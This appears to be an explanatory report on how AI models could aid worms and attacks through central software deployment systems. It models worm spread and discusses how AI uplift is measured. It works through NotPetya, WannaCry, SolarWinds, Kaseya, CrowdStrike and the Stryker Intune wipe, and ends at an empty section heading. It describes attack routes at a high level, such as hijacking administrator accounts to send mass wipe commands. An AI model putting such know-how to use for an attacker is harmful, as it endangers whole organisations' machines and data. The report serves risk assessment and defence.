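# AI-assisted exploits and worms, and the central systems that deploy software

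## How exploits, worms and central software deployment work

Attackers have two main ways to run harmful code on many computers. They can release a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. Or they can take over a central deployment system, which installs software or sends commands to many machines from one place, and use it to deliver the code. Companies, hospitals and governments depend on these systems because they have too many computers to update by hand. AI models are relevant to both methods because they have become much better at finding weaknesses in software and writing code that exploits them. But the two methods require different skills, so a model that helps a lot with one may add little to the other.

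### Flaws, exploits and worms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability, or flaw, as a weakness that someone could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to make a machine do what its owner did not permit. A patch is the correction that the software's maker sends out.

Suppose a messaging app displays pictures as soon as they arrive, and its programmers forgot to handle one kind of malformed picture safely. That oversight is a flaw, and a picture built to take advantage of it and run the sender's commands on the phone is an exploit. Security engineers call this remote code execution because the sender can be anywhere in the world. The harm the commands can do depends on their privilege, meaning what the operating system lets them access. With the app's own privilege, they may reach only its messages.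 With the highest privilege (root on Linux and macOS, SYSTEM on Windows), they can read, change or erase nearly everything on the device. If the commands also send the same picture to every contact in the address book, and those phones do the same, the picture is a worm.

A zero-day is a flaw for which no patch exists when someone finds or uses it. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. Once the maker discloses the flaw, usually with a patch, it becomes an N-day. Attackers can still exploit it on any phone whose owner has not installed the update.

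N-days can do a lot of damage. In January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw that a researcher had found the previous July and that Microsoft had patched before the public heard of it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the worm still infected at least 75,000 machines.

### Inside a central deployment system

Puppet, which organisations use to configure their servers, is a good example of how central deployment usually works. An administrator records on a primary server which programs, settings and accounts each machine should have. Each machine runs an agent, a small program that works in the background. According to Puppet's documentation, the agent sends the server facts about its machine every 30 minutes by default and requests a "catalog", a description of the desired state. The server compiles the catalog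 and returns it, and the agent then compares the machine with the catalog and changes whatever differs.

The agent needs high privileges to make those changes. Puppet normally runs it as root so that it can manage the whole system, and Oracle's *Puppet Agents* gives the same reason, that an agent with fewer rights could not modify most of the configuration. So every machine in the fleet (all the machines that one central deployment system controls) runs a program with nearly unlimited power that regularly fetches instructions from one server.

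Agent and server prove their identities to each other with certificates over an encrypted connection, which keeps out an impostor server. This doesn't protect against an unauthorized person using the genuine server, because the agent checks where an instruction came from but can't check whether the person who entered it was allowed to. Puppet's regular runs also reverse unwanted local changes, so if a technician repairs one machine by hand while the bad instruction is still on the server, Puppet may undo the repair half an hour later.

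Other products differ in whether the server or the managed machine starts the connection. When an administrator changes something in Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing laptops and phones, it notifies online devices, which then connect to collect their pending actions, policies and apps. According to Microsoft's documentation, devices also check in about every eight hours, and a device that was switched off catches up at its next check-in. Clients of Configuration Manager, Microsoft's older product for machines on an organisation's own network, check for new policy every 60 minutes by default. Unlike these products, Ansible needs no permanent agent. Red Hat's *How Ansible works* describes a control machine that logs in to each managed machine with stored or supplied credentials, pushes small programs to it, runs them and removes them. Anyone who holds both the control machine and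 its logins can reach every machine on its list.

Attackers can misuse a central deployment system without exploiting a flaw. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017, last revised May 2026), entry T1072 in a public database of attackers' techniques, describes how access to such a system may let an attacker run code remotely on all connected machines, such as to wipe every hard drive. Its examples span several years and quite different motives. The group APT32 spread malware through a security product's management console as an ordinary deployment task. The Medusa ransomware group sent out its encryption program through deployment software. The entry also records a group that ordered remote wipes from a privileged Intune account, the kind of attack that hit the medical-technology company Stryker.

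According to MITRE ATT&CK, an attacker sometimes needs only a local login on the deployment server and sometimes needs a particular administrator's account.

### Who controls what

Three sorts of system get lumped together in discussions of this risk, although different people hold the keys to each.

| System | Who decides what it delivers | Which machines it reaches | What sets off an installation |
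|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update channel | The company that makes the software | Every customer's machines that run the product | The product checks for updates, often without asking the user |
| Endpoint management system (Intune, Configuration Manager, Puppet, Ansible) | The organisation's own administrators, or a contractor they have let in | That organisation's machines | An administrator's command or the agent's next check-in |
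| Package registry (such as npm, for JavaScript) | The maintainers of each package; a separate operator runs the registry | Any machine whose software depends on the package | A developer or an automated build fetches a new version |

Puppet and Ansible are, strictly speaking, configuration tools and are more common on servers than on staff laptops, but in terms of reach they belong with the endpoint management systems. Cloud services make the rows slightly less distinct. With Intune, for example, the customer decides what its devices install, but Microsoft runs the servers that carry out the decision.

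Unlike the operators of other central deployment systems, a package registry's operator cannot order a machine to install anything, so a poisoned package spreads only as fast as people and build systems fetch it. But thousands of unrelated organisations may fetch the same package, many of them on build servers that prepare software for customers. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust, and it can start from a registry or a vendor's update channel. An attack through an organisation's own endpoint management system normally stays inside that organisation, however large it is.

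### Two kinds of reach

The two routes also grow differently. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, worked out the standard model for a worm that picks its targets at random. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and *K* the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the outset. As *a* rises, more and more attempts land on machines that already have the worm, so each copy's success rate falls to *K*(1 − *a*). That gives

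d*a*/d*t* = *K a* (1 − *a*)

and the solution is the logistic curve, *a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the moment at which the worm holds half the machines. Growth is close to exponential early on and flattens as targets run out.

The following comparison uses invented numbers. A worm starts on one of 100,000 vulnerable machines, and the number of infected machines at first doubles every hour, so *K* is ln 2, or about 0.69. Setting *a* to 1/100,000 at the start gives *T* = ln(99,999)/0.693, or about 16.6 hours. In the second case, an attacker has just placed an instruction on the server that manages a fleet of 100,000 machines, whose agents check in evenly over eight hours. The number of machines reached grows linearly, by 12,500 an hour.

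| Hours since the start | Machines the worm holds | Fleet machines reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 50,000 |
| 8 | about 255 | 100,000 |
| 12 | about 3,900 | 100,000 |
| 16.6 | about 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | about 91,300 | 100,000 |

The attacker in the second case has used no exploit on any of the 100,000 machines.

The worm's rate in this example is plausible. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, fitted the curve with a *K* of about 1.8 during its July outbreak and about 0.7 when it resumed spreading on 1 August. A *K* of 0.7 is almost exactly one doubling an hour. The eight-hour fleet, however, is slow. Cabello Serrano (2026), a product manager on the Intune team, reports in the post *Speed where it matters* that 90% of policy updates, app deployments and device actions take less than an hour, and describes the eight-hour figure as routine maintenance for idle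 devices. Administrators who commented under the post found delivery much less predictable than that. With Puppet's default interval of 30 minutes, half of a fleet whose check-ins are evenly spread would be covered in 15 minutes.

A worm can be faster than a fleet. Slammer reached more than 90% of its vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, which is shorter than any of the check-in intervals above. But the model from Staniford and colleagues favors the worm, because it assumes that nobody patches during the outbreak and that every machine can reach every other, which firewalls prevent in practice. The straight line for the fleet is also optimistic, because it assumes that all the machines are switched on.

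What matters more than the hours, I think most defenders would agree, is which machines are exposed at all.

A worm can only infect machines that still have the flaw. When Code Red returned in August, Staniford and colleagues read its lower *K* as a sign that owners had repaired slightly more than half the servers in eleven days, which protected those machines and slowed the worm's spread to others. Patching does not protect a machine against a hostile instruction from its management server. The best-maintained laptop in the fleet will carry out the instruction too, and may well do so sooner than others because it is more likely to be online and checking in properly. Staniford and colleagues also point out that a random worm spreads faster when the vulnerable software is more widespread, because each attempt is more likely to hit a target. With ten times as many vulnerable machines, *K* in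 the example would rise about tenfold, and the worm would infect half of them in roughly two hours instead of 16.6. A management server would take as long to cover a fleet ten times larger as it did the original one, provided it could handle the load.

Some attacks use both central software deployment and worms. In 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya entered networks through a vendor's update channel and then spread inside them as a worm.

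### Where AI could help an attacker

It helps to break an attack into stages, because an AI model can be strong at one and useless at the next:

- finding a flaw in software that the target runs
- writing an exploit that works reliably against it
- gaining control of a central deployment system
- spreading to further machines
- causing damage, for instance by erasing or encrypting data

A worm's author needs everything on this list except control of a central system. An attacker who uses a deployment system can often do without a flaw or an exploit, because a stolen administrator password is enough and the system itself spreads the attack. The attacker may not need malware either, if the console has a wipe command. Better exploit writing therefore helps the worm's author directly, but it helps the other attacker mainly when they break in through a flaw in the deployment server. For stealing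 a password, an AI model's skill at writing convincing messages may matter more than its skill with code.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) describe the leading models of late 2025 as strong at discovering vulnerabilities but weak at developing exploits. They report that models became dramatically better at developing exploits during 2026. They regard the most powerful exploits, which they call "elite exploits", as the main bottleneck for worms that destroy data. If they are right, a model that can also write such exploits changes the danger from worms much more than one that only finds more flaws.

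Investigators of real attacks also separate the stages. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used the tactics and techniques in MITRE's database to classify the misuse that the AI company Anthropic had investigated over the past year. They argue that the results challenge the common assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk the attacker poses.

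### Uplift, and why a test score does not measure it

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several incompatible uses of the term. The research organisation RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has applied it to help for bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and applied it to the difference between one model version and the next, which leaves out the human.

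The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers set two comparable groups the same task but give only one access to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework that bases its danger threshold on this comparison. A model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it would provide "material uplift", beyond what other public tools and research offer, that enables a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

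To get a capability score, testers give a model a fixed set of problems and count how many it solves. Suppose a model writes working exploits for 70% of the flaws in such a test. Without a baseline, the score doesn't show whether the people who might misuse the model could already have done the same with existing tools. It also doesn't show whether they could get the model to cooperate, whether the test flaws resemble those in well-defended software, or whether exploit writing was what had been holding them back. An attacker who already has an administrator's password, for example, gains nothing from the model's ability to write exploits. Low scores are also hard to interpret, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to the shortage of published accounts of how capabilities lead to harm.

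Trials also have weaknesses. Members of the control group may secretly use an AI model, the developer may update the model partway through, and results from a short, artificial task may not apply to months of real work. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one particular combination of people, task and model.

Where no trial exists, researchers can estimate uplift with a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as a ratio:

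efficacy uplift = expected probability of a successful attack with AI / expected probability without it

The ratio can mislead on its own because it doesn't show the absolute gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lone criminal's chance of success rises from 2% to 6% and a state team's rises from 60% to 72%. The criminal's uplift is 3 and the state team's is only 1.2, but the state team has gained 12 percentage points and the criminal only 4.

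*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about biological weapons. States and similarly well-resourced groups may receive less relative uplift because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they have specialists and good facilities. It is unclear whether this pattern applies to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* found no strong correlation between an attacker's capability and the efficacy uplift, but its figures are modelled estimates, not observations of attackers. The AI models of the time raised the chance of success above the baseline in all but two of its attack scenarios.

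## Four harmful central updates, from NotPetya to CrowdStrike

Four events between 2017 and 2024 show how much harm central deployment systems can spread without modern AI. In three, attackers abused software that their victims trusted. In the fourth, a security company mistakenly sent a faulty file that disabled millions of machines. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that used no central system, is a useful comparison.

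### NotPetya

According to Halstead and Righetti, about 80% of Ukrainian firms used an accounting program called M.E.Doc in 2017. The program's maker delivered updates from its own server, so anyone who controlled those updates could run code inside most of the country's companies.

The attackers had that control for more than ten weeks before they did any visible damage. The security company ESET discovered a backdoor, a hidden way in, inside one of M.E.Doc's genuine modules. According to ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), it is very unlikely that the attackers could have added it without access to the program's source code. At least three updates carried the backdoor, and Dark Reading's *Updates to NotPetya Lead to Server Seizure at Ukrainian Software Firm* dates them to 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Investigators from Cisco's security team, Talos, went to the company's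 premises. Their report, *The MeDoc Connection*, explains that the attackers used stolen credentials to reconfigure the update server so that it passed connections on to a server of their own.

The backdoor would have been useful for spying. According to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials*, it collected each client's name and EDRPOU code (the number under which Ukraine registers a legal entity), stole email passwords, and could download and run further programs. The attackers could use the names and codes to tell whose machine they were on.

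On 27 June they used it to destroy data. NotPetya encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but ESET concluded that the attackers wanted to cause damage and had done what they could to make recovery very unlikely. Halstead and Righetti attribute the attack to Russia, which was in armed conflict with Ukraine at the time, and think the ransom note was probably meant to make it look like ordinary crime.

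An accounting program typically runs on only a few of a company's computers. NotPetya entered thousands of companies through the program's update channel, then spread from the accounts department to other computers. To infect machines without a Microsoft patch from March, it used two exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and lost. To infect patched machines, it logged in through Windows' own administration tools, using passwords taken from the memory of computers it had already infected. Gofman (2017), in *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis NotPetya*, called these steps sophisticated and apparently well tested. A company that had patched nearly all of its machines could still lose them if an infected one held an administrator's password.

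NotPetya searched for computers to infect only on the networks it was already in. It spread beyond Ukraine because companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their operations. It got into the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in Ukraine that had M.E.Doc installed. The worm also hit many companies in Russia, presumably by accident.

Cisco Talos reports that Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. The number of affected machines is much less certain. Halstead and Righetti calculate roughly 670,000 worldwide from an estimate of 500,000 in Ukraine and ESET's finding that Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. The 500,000 estimate comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from what he saw while helping several large organisations.

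Nobody found a way to switch NotPetya off. The authorities later seized servers at M.E.Doc's maker, but too late to help the networks the worm had already entered. The worm's own design was the main limit on its spread.

### WannaCry and the leaked exploits

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, about six weeks before NotPetya. It had no vendor's server to start from, so each infected machine looked for vulnerable machines on its local network and at random internet addresses, and used an exploit to infect them. It then encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea.

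WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti cite a doubling time of about 1.2 hours. In the worm model from Staniford and colleagues, that corresponds to a *K* of about 0.58, a little below Code Red's when it returned in August 2001. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page, and it held back if one did. The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the damage by registering that address. The security company Kryptos Logic claims that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Since the same machine can appear in that count many times, the number of computers saved is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. It is unclear why the check was there, though Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out before its developers had finished it.

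Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had developed by 2012 and used for spying for at least five years. It used a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol, needed no password or click from the user, and gave the attacker SYSTEM privileges. About 400 million computers had the flaw before the patch. EternalBlue meets every part of GovAI's definition of an elite exploit. According to public reporting that Halstead and Righetti cite, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code.

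A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft early in 2017, and the rest happened quickly:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Researchers find an early WannaCry that cannot spread |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue; M.E.Doc sends out its first known backdoored update |
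| 12 May | WannaCry |
| 27 June | NotPetya |

By the time of both attacks, the vulnerability that EternalBlue exploited was an N-day. WannaCry's victims had had about two months to install the patch, and NotPetya's three and a half.

I think the February entry is the most informative, because it suggests that WannaCry's developers had ransomware but lacked a way to spread it. The leak gave them one, and they released the worm four weeks later. Halstead and Righetti treat the episode as a natural experiment that supports their view that elite exploits are the main bottleneck. They also acknowledge a second reading, in which Russia and North Korea could write such exploits themselves but kept them for espionage. A state loses nothing by using a leaked exploit, because everyone is about to patch against it anyway. Halstead and Righetti think Russia probably had the ability and North Korea may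 not have. On either reading, such exploits were scarce even for states.

NotPetya is weaker evidence for the argument than WannaCry. The attackers got into M.E.Doc with stolen credentials, and the worm could use stolen passwords to spread across a patched network. Without the leaked exploits, it would presumably have infected fewer machines but would still have reached thousands of companies.

### What the two worms cost

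Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage (range $3–10 billion) and WannaCry about $1 billion (range $1–4 billion). The evidence for all these figures is thin.

For NotPetya, they found only one study with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). It added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. It then compared businesses that traded with those eight against similar businesses that didn't, and attributed a further $7.3 billion of lost revenue to the attack. The total, $9.1 billion, is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

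That total may be too high, since a sale that one firm lost may have gone to a competitor or happened a month later. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. A rough correction for the missing victims raises it to about $17 billion. A second method starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. Dividing that by the number of infections gives about $1,100 per machine in Ukraine, and scaling the cost up for richer countries gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called all such calculations rather arbitrary. Halstead and Righetti trust the first method more, so they estimate $10 billion.

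The estimate for WannaCry is even less reliable. For an upper bound, they multiply 230,000 machines by about $17,000, the cost of a NotPetya infection, to get roughly $4 billion. WannaCry did less harm to each computer, so the true figure should be lower. They base their $1 billion estimate on a study that put the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics in England's National Health Service (NHS) at about £6 million, which they scaled up to the whole service and then to the world.

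The estimate depends heavily on the scaling. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti also take a government estimate of £92 million for the NHS and assume that the world economy suffered in the same proportion as the health service. Using the two NHS figures as the ends of the range, this gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion. The assumption is doubtful, because the NHS was one of the best-known victims and probably suffered more than most organisations. Still, one assumption changes the estimate this much, which is a reason to treat $1 billion as a guess at the order of magnitude.

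Estimates for older worms are less reliable. A dataset of major cyberattacks lists $65 billion in damage for the email worm SoBig, while estimates given at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The author of the Melissa worm accepted in a plea agreement that he had caused more than $80 million in damage, while a later source gives over $1 billion without showing a calculation. A US government review found that the most expensive of the other large cyberattacks were the breaches of the Office of Personnel Management, at $760 million, and the health insurer Anthem, at $376 million. If those figures and GovAI's are roughly right, the two worms of 2017 may be the most expensive cyberattacks so far.

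### SolarWinds

The Texan company SolarWinds makes Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Between March and June 2020 it sent customers Orion updates that contained a backdoor, later named SUNBURST. SecurityWeek reports that the United States and others attribute the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Russia denied involvement.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed. They attacked the build environment, the automated system that turns source code into the finished program, and used a tool to insert SUNBURST while Orion was being assembled. They never changed the source code that SolarWinds' programmers worked on, so a programmer who reread it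 would have found nothing wrong.

Digital signatures didn't help either. A signature shows which company released a file and that nobody has altered it since. The hidden code was already in the updates when SolarWinds signed them, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

The company said in a filing with the US financial regulator, summarised by Krebs on Security (2020), that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a version with the code. It later estimated that the intruders had actually hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, about one in 180 of those who may have downloaded it.

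Part of that drop has a technical explanation, because SUNBURST had to contact a server that the intruders ran before they could use it. Customers who downloaded the update but never installed it were safe, as were those who installed it on a server with no internet connection. SolarWinds used a sample of internet address lookups to estimate how many of the remaining customers had machines that communicated with the intruders' server, and found very few. The company sees this as a sign of a highly targeted operation. It has an interest in a low number, but the US government's count was close to its estimate. In a briefing cited in CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, a White House official gave a count of about 100 private-sector entities and nine federal agencies.

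The spies therefore chose to use only a small part of the access they had, which made sense for espionage because each further break-in risked detection. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would not have had that reason to hold back. Destructive code also doesn't need to wait for outside instructions, so even servers without an internet connection might not have been safe. The figure of up to 18,000 customers is a better measure of the update channel's reach than the figure of fewer than 100, which reflects what this attacker wanted. Each of those 18,000 may also have had a large network behind its Orion server.

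The operation went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to the Reuters reporters Stubbs and Satter, and reached the US Treasury and Commerce departments. It ended because the security company FireEye found the corrupted updates while investigating a breach. FireEye warned SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. SolarWinds then released clean versions, the US Department of Homeland Security told users to disconnect the software, and Microsoft took over a key domain name the intruders had used to control infected systems.

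SolarWinds has not established how the attackers first got in. It considers three explanations most likely, of which only the first requires an exploit: a zero-day vulnerability in another company's product, password guessing, or a deceptive message to an employee.

### Kaseya

Many small businesses pay a managed service provider to look after their computers. The provider needs an endpoint management system that covers all its clients. The software company Kaseya sells one called VSA, which some providers rented from Kaseya as a cloud service and others ran on their own servers.

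On 2 July 2021, just before the US Independence Day holiday, the ransomware gang REvil attacked the second group. Kaseya's incident report, which TechTarget quotes, says the attackers exploited zero-days to get past VSA's login and run commands. They then used the product's standard functions to send ransomware to the clients' computers. Kaseya found no sign that they had altered VSA's code. REvil attacked the management servers directly instead of going through the vendor's update channel, as the SolarWinds intruders had, so each server it took over gave it access to the computers of one provider's clients.

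Kaseya already knew about the flaw. Wietse Boonstra, a researcher at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), had found it and several others, which the institute had reported to the company. CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang* reports that Kaseya fixed four of the flaws in April and May and began to update its cloud service against two more on 26 June. It planned to give the same version to providers with their own servers on 7 July. REvil attacked those providers five days before that date. Kaseya found no evidence that any cloud customer was compromised.

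According to Kaseya's *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021), the attack directly compromised fewer than 60 Kaseya customers and, through them, fewer than 1,500 other businesses. In a press release, Kaseya (2021) stressed that this was a small share of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses its customers manage. The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021), published while victims were still coming forward, reported that outside experts suspected the count was too low. Verdict mentions disruption at grocery stores, schools and a national railway.

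On Kaseya's figures, each compromised customer passed the attack on to about 25 businesses, roughly in line with the average of 23 to 29 managed businesses for each of the company's 35,000 customers. DIVD's *Case Kaseya* reports that its first scan found more than 2,000 service providers with VSA servers on the internet. If REvil had compromised all of them and each had 25 clients, the attack would have reached about 50,000 businesses. This estimate is rough, since providers with their own servers may have had more clients than average, but it suggests that the gang used perhaps 3% of the access open to it.

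Kaseya credits its own speed for the small number of providers hit. It learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m., shut down its cloud service within an hour and urged providers to turn off their own servers. The providers also acted quickly. *Kaseya Case Update 2* (Gevers, 2021) reports that the number of reachable servers fell from over 2,200 to fewer than 140 within 48 hours. But a management server can deliver software much faster than that. Many servers probably stayed online for hours after the first warning, so the shutdown may not be the whole reason that so few providers were hit. REvil may have chosen its targets, or prepared for only some of them.

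The response also disrupted Kaseya's customers, who had no working central system for nine days, until Kaseya released the patch and began to restore the cloud service on 11 July. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, advised those customers' clients to go back to installing patches by hand. On 21 July Kaseya obtained a key that unlocked the encrypted files. Kaseya said the key came from a third party and that it had paid no ransom, directly or indirectly.

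### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' machines and regularly receives new files describing what to look for. In July 2024, a faulty file crashed Windows computers that received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air, and left customers without access to healthcare and banking services.

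So few machines could cause so much trouble because of who owned them. Microsoft pointed out that many enterprises that run critical services use CrowdStrike. Airlines and hospitals are more likely than households to pay for such software, so a disproportionate share of the machines that run it are ones other people depend on.

The repair was simple but slow. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*, someone had to start each computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows for repairs, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that this meant repairing the machines one at a time unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. CrowdStrike couldn't use its normal central update channel to fix computers that crashed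 before they could receive a corrected file.

The same channel would have let an attacker put a file on at least 8.5 million machines without any customer approving it. The total number of machines running the company's software was presumably larger, because computers that were switched off at the time may not have received the faulty update. Even 8.5 million is about 13 times the estimate for NotPetya and 37 times the estimate for WannaCry. Some older worms spread further, such as ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million computers in ten days in 2000, when email filters were poor.

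But the outage is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is. CrowdStrike didn't have to break into anything, whereas the SolarWinds intruders were inside the company for more than a year before they shipped any harmful code. Also, a file that crashes a program doesn't necessarily let its author run commands, so an attacker might have needed to tamper with the program itself, which may go through stricter checks. A staged rollout, which sends an update to a small share of computers first, could have limited the harm from either a crash or an attack.

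In another respect, an attack could be more damaging than this outage. The affected computers kept their data and worked again once the file was gone. If an attacker had erased the same 8.5 million disks, their owners would have needed backups, and many organisations would have found theirs incomplete.

### What limited each event

| Event | Actually hit | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | about 670,000 machines | unknown; the worm did not search the open internet |
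| WannaCry | about 230,000 machines | tens of millions, according to Kryptos Logic |
| SolarWinds | fewer than 100 customers | up to 18,000 customers |
| Kaseya | fewer than 60 customers and 1,500 businesses they served | over 2,000 service providers, perhaps 50,000 clients |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million machines | somewhat more, if some were switched off |

The attackers' intent seems to have been the main limit on the damage from the two Russian operations. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to stay hidden. NotPetya's creators wanted to hurt Ukraine, and they kept the worm inside networks even though WannaCry had just shown that EternalBlue worked across the open internet. Attackers with good access also have a reason to hold back, because they can normally use it for destruction only once. Cisco's analysts, quoted in SecurityWeek, said that NotPetya's creators had "burned a significant capability"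 by giving up their access to M.E.Doc. Someone who only wanted to cause as much damage as possible would not care about losing that access.

A criminal gang is somewhere in between. REvil had no use for quiet access to a dentist's computers. But Halstead and Righetti note some reasons for ransomware gangs to keep their attacks small, such as having to negotiate with thousands of victims and the police attention that a huge outbreak attracts. We can only guess whether any of this influenced REvil.

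The attacks required different skills. WannaCry's developers needed an exploit they apparently couldn't write, and they then lost much of its advantage through a careless kill switch. At Kaseya, the REvil gang needed a working exploit for a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The M.E.Doc attackers had stolen credentials, and the difficult part at SolarWinds was understanding the build environment and remaining in it undetected. Better exploit writing would clearly have helped WannaCry's developers and REvil. It might have helped someone get into SolarWinds, and there is little sign that the M.E.Doc attackers lacked that skill.

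Access was the decisive limit for WannaCry, which had to find its victims one by one. Access also limited the Kaseya attack, but for the more ordinary reason that Kaseya had begun patching its cloud service six days earlier. This was partly luck. If the Dutch researchers had not reported the flaws in the spring, Kaseya would have had no nearly finished patch to release, and its cloud customers might also have been exposed.

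None of these limits applied to the faulty CrowdStrike file. The company had full access and the skill to deliver updates, and it saw no reason to hold this one back because it believed the file was safe. Only the size of its customer base limited the number of machines affected, and it was luck that the fault left their data intact.

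## The Stryker wipe and the flaw in Windows' update server

SolarWinds, Kaseya and the maker of M.E.Doc all supplied software to other organisations, and attackers used these suppliers to reach their customers. Two more recent cases involve systems that organisations use to manage their own machines. In March 2026, intruders at the medical technology company Stryker reportedly took over the account of an administrator with authority over the company's management system and used that system to erase its devices. In October 2025, attackers broke into Windows update servers by exploiting a flaw in the server software, which they could do without an account on the servers.

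### The attack on Stryker

Stryker makes hospital beds, defibrillators, surgical robots and implants. It has 56,000 employees in 61 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker*. On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the United States and Iran went to war, staff in several countries found that someone had wiped their work laptops and phones overnight.

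Most of what is known about the method comes from unnamed sources. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, one told the news site BleepingComputer that the intruders compromised an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator. A Global Administrator has the most powerful role in an organisation's Microsoft cloud environment and can change settings and permissions for everyone else. The intruders then reportedly sent Intune's wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* repeats a similar account that another unnamed source gave Krebs on Security, in which the command went to all connected devices.

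Companies need a wipe command because employees lose laptops and leave their jobs with company data on their phones. Intune delivers the command in much the same way it delivers a new app.

The attack was also fast. The source said the wipes happened between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, according to Fixed Intel, which reposted the BleepingComputer article. Employees on Reddit mentioned 3:30 a.m. on the US east coast, which is 7:30 UTC and falls within that window. This means the attackers erased about 27,000 devices an hour, which is plausible given the delivery times that Intune's team reports.

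### Three accounts of the damage

| Who gave the account | Devices wiped | How |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker | 40,000 laptops, plus phones | An intruder in its "Microsoft environment", who also used a malicious file |
| BleepingComputer's unnamed source | nearly 80,000 | Intune's wipe command, sent from a new Global Administrator account |
| Handala, the group that claimed the attack | over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices | No reliable account |

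Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave the company's number to investors on 30 April (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). It is compatible with the figure of nearly 80,000, because Lobo counted laptops but gave no number for the phones he also mentioned. Phones and other computers could make up the difference.

Handala's number is harder to believe. It would mean more than three and a half wiped devices for every employee, although servers would account for some of them. The group also claimed to have shut offices in 79 countries, 18 more than Tom's Hardware lists for the whole company. The Justice Department describes the group's websites as tools for psychological operations, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. The Record's later article *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* nevertheless gives "more than 200,000" wiped devices as a fact, without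 citing a source.

It is also unclear whether the intruders stole anything. Handala claimed to have taken 50 terabytes of data, but no independent evidence supports that figure. The BleepingComputer article reported that investigators had found no indication of theft, while The Record reported that the group had posted information stolen from Stryker on one of its sites. A small theft would fit both reports.

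### Later findings

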